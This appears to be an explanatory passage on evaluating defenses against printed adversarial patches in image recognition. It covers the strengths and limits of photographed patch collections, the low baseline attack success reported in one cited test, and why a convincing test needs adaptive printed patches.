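Sets like this contain effects that simulations handle badly, such as glare, paper texture, blur and a patch seen at a slant, so they can reveal a defense that works only on clean digital patches. They can also show how often a defense blacks out a harmless object, such as a shop sign, by mistake. Because every team gets the same photographs, differences in score come from the defenses and not from how each team printed its patches.

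Collections of photographed patches cannot show what happens when the attacker responds to a defense. The patches predate most current defenses, and nobody can change a patch inside a finished photograph, so every test on such a set is static, however realistic it looks. Fewer than 8% of the attacks in Liu and colleagues' test succeeded with no defense, so even a perfect defense could improve the result by less than eight percentage points, and a mediocre one would look nearly as good. A defense trained on part of the collection can also gain an advantage by memorizing the printed designs, if the same ones appear in both the training and the test photographs.

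A physical test that could refute a defense needs new printed patches, optimized against that defense and photographed beside a static patch and a harmless poster of the same size. Repeating this for each version of the defense takes paper, time and a camera crew. It makes sense to run the digital attack first, with the limits of printing built in, and to print only if that attack succeeds, since a patch that fails digitally is unlikely to do better in print.
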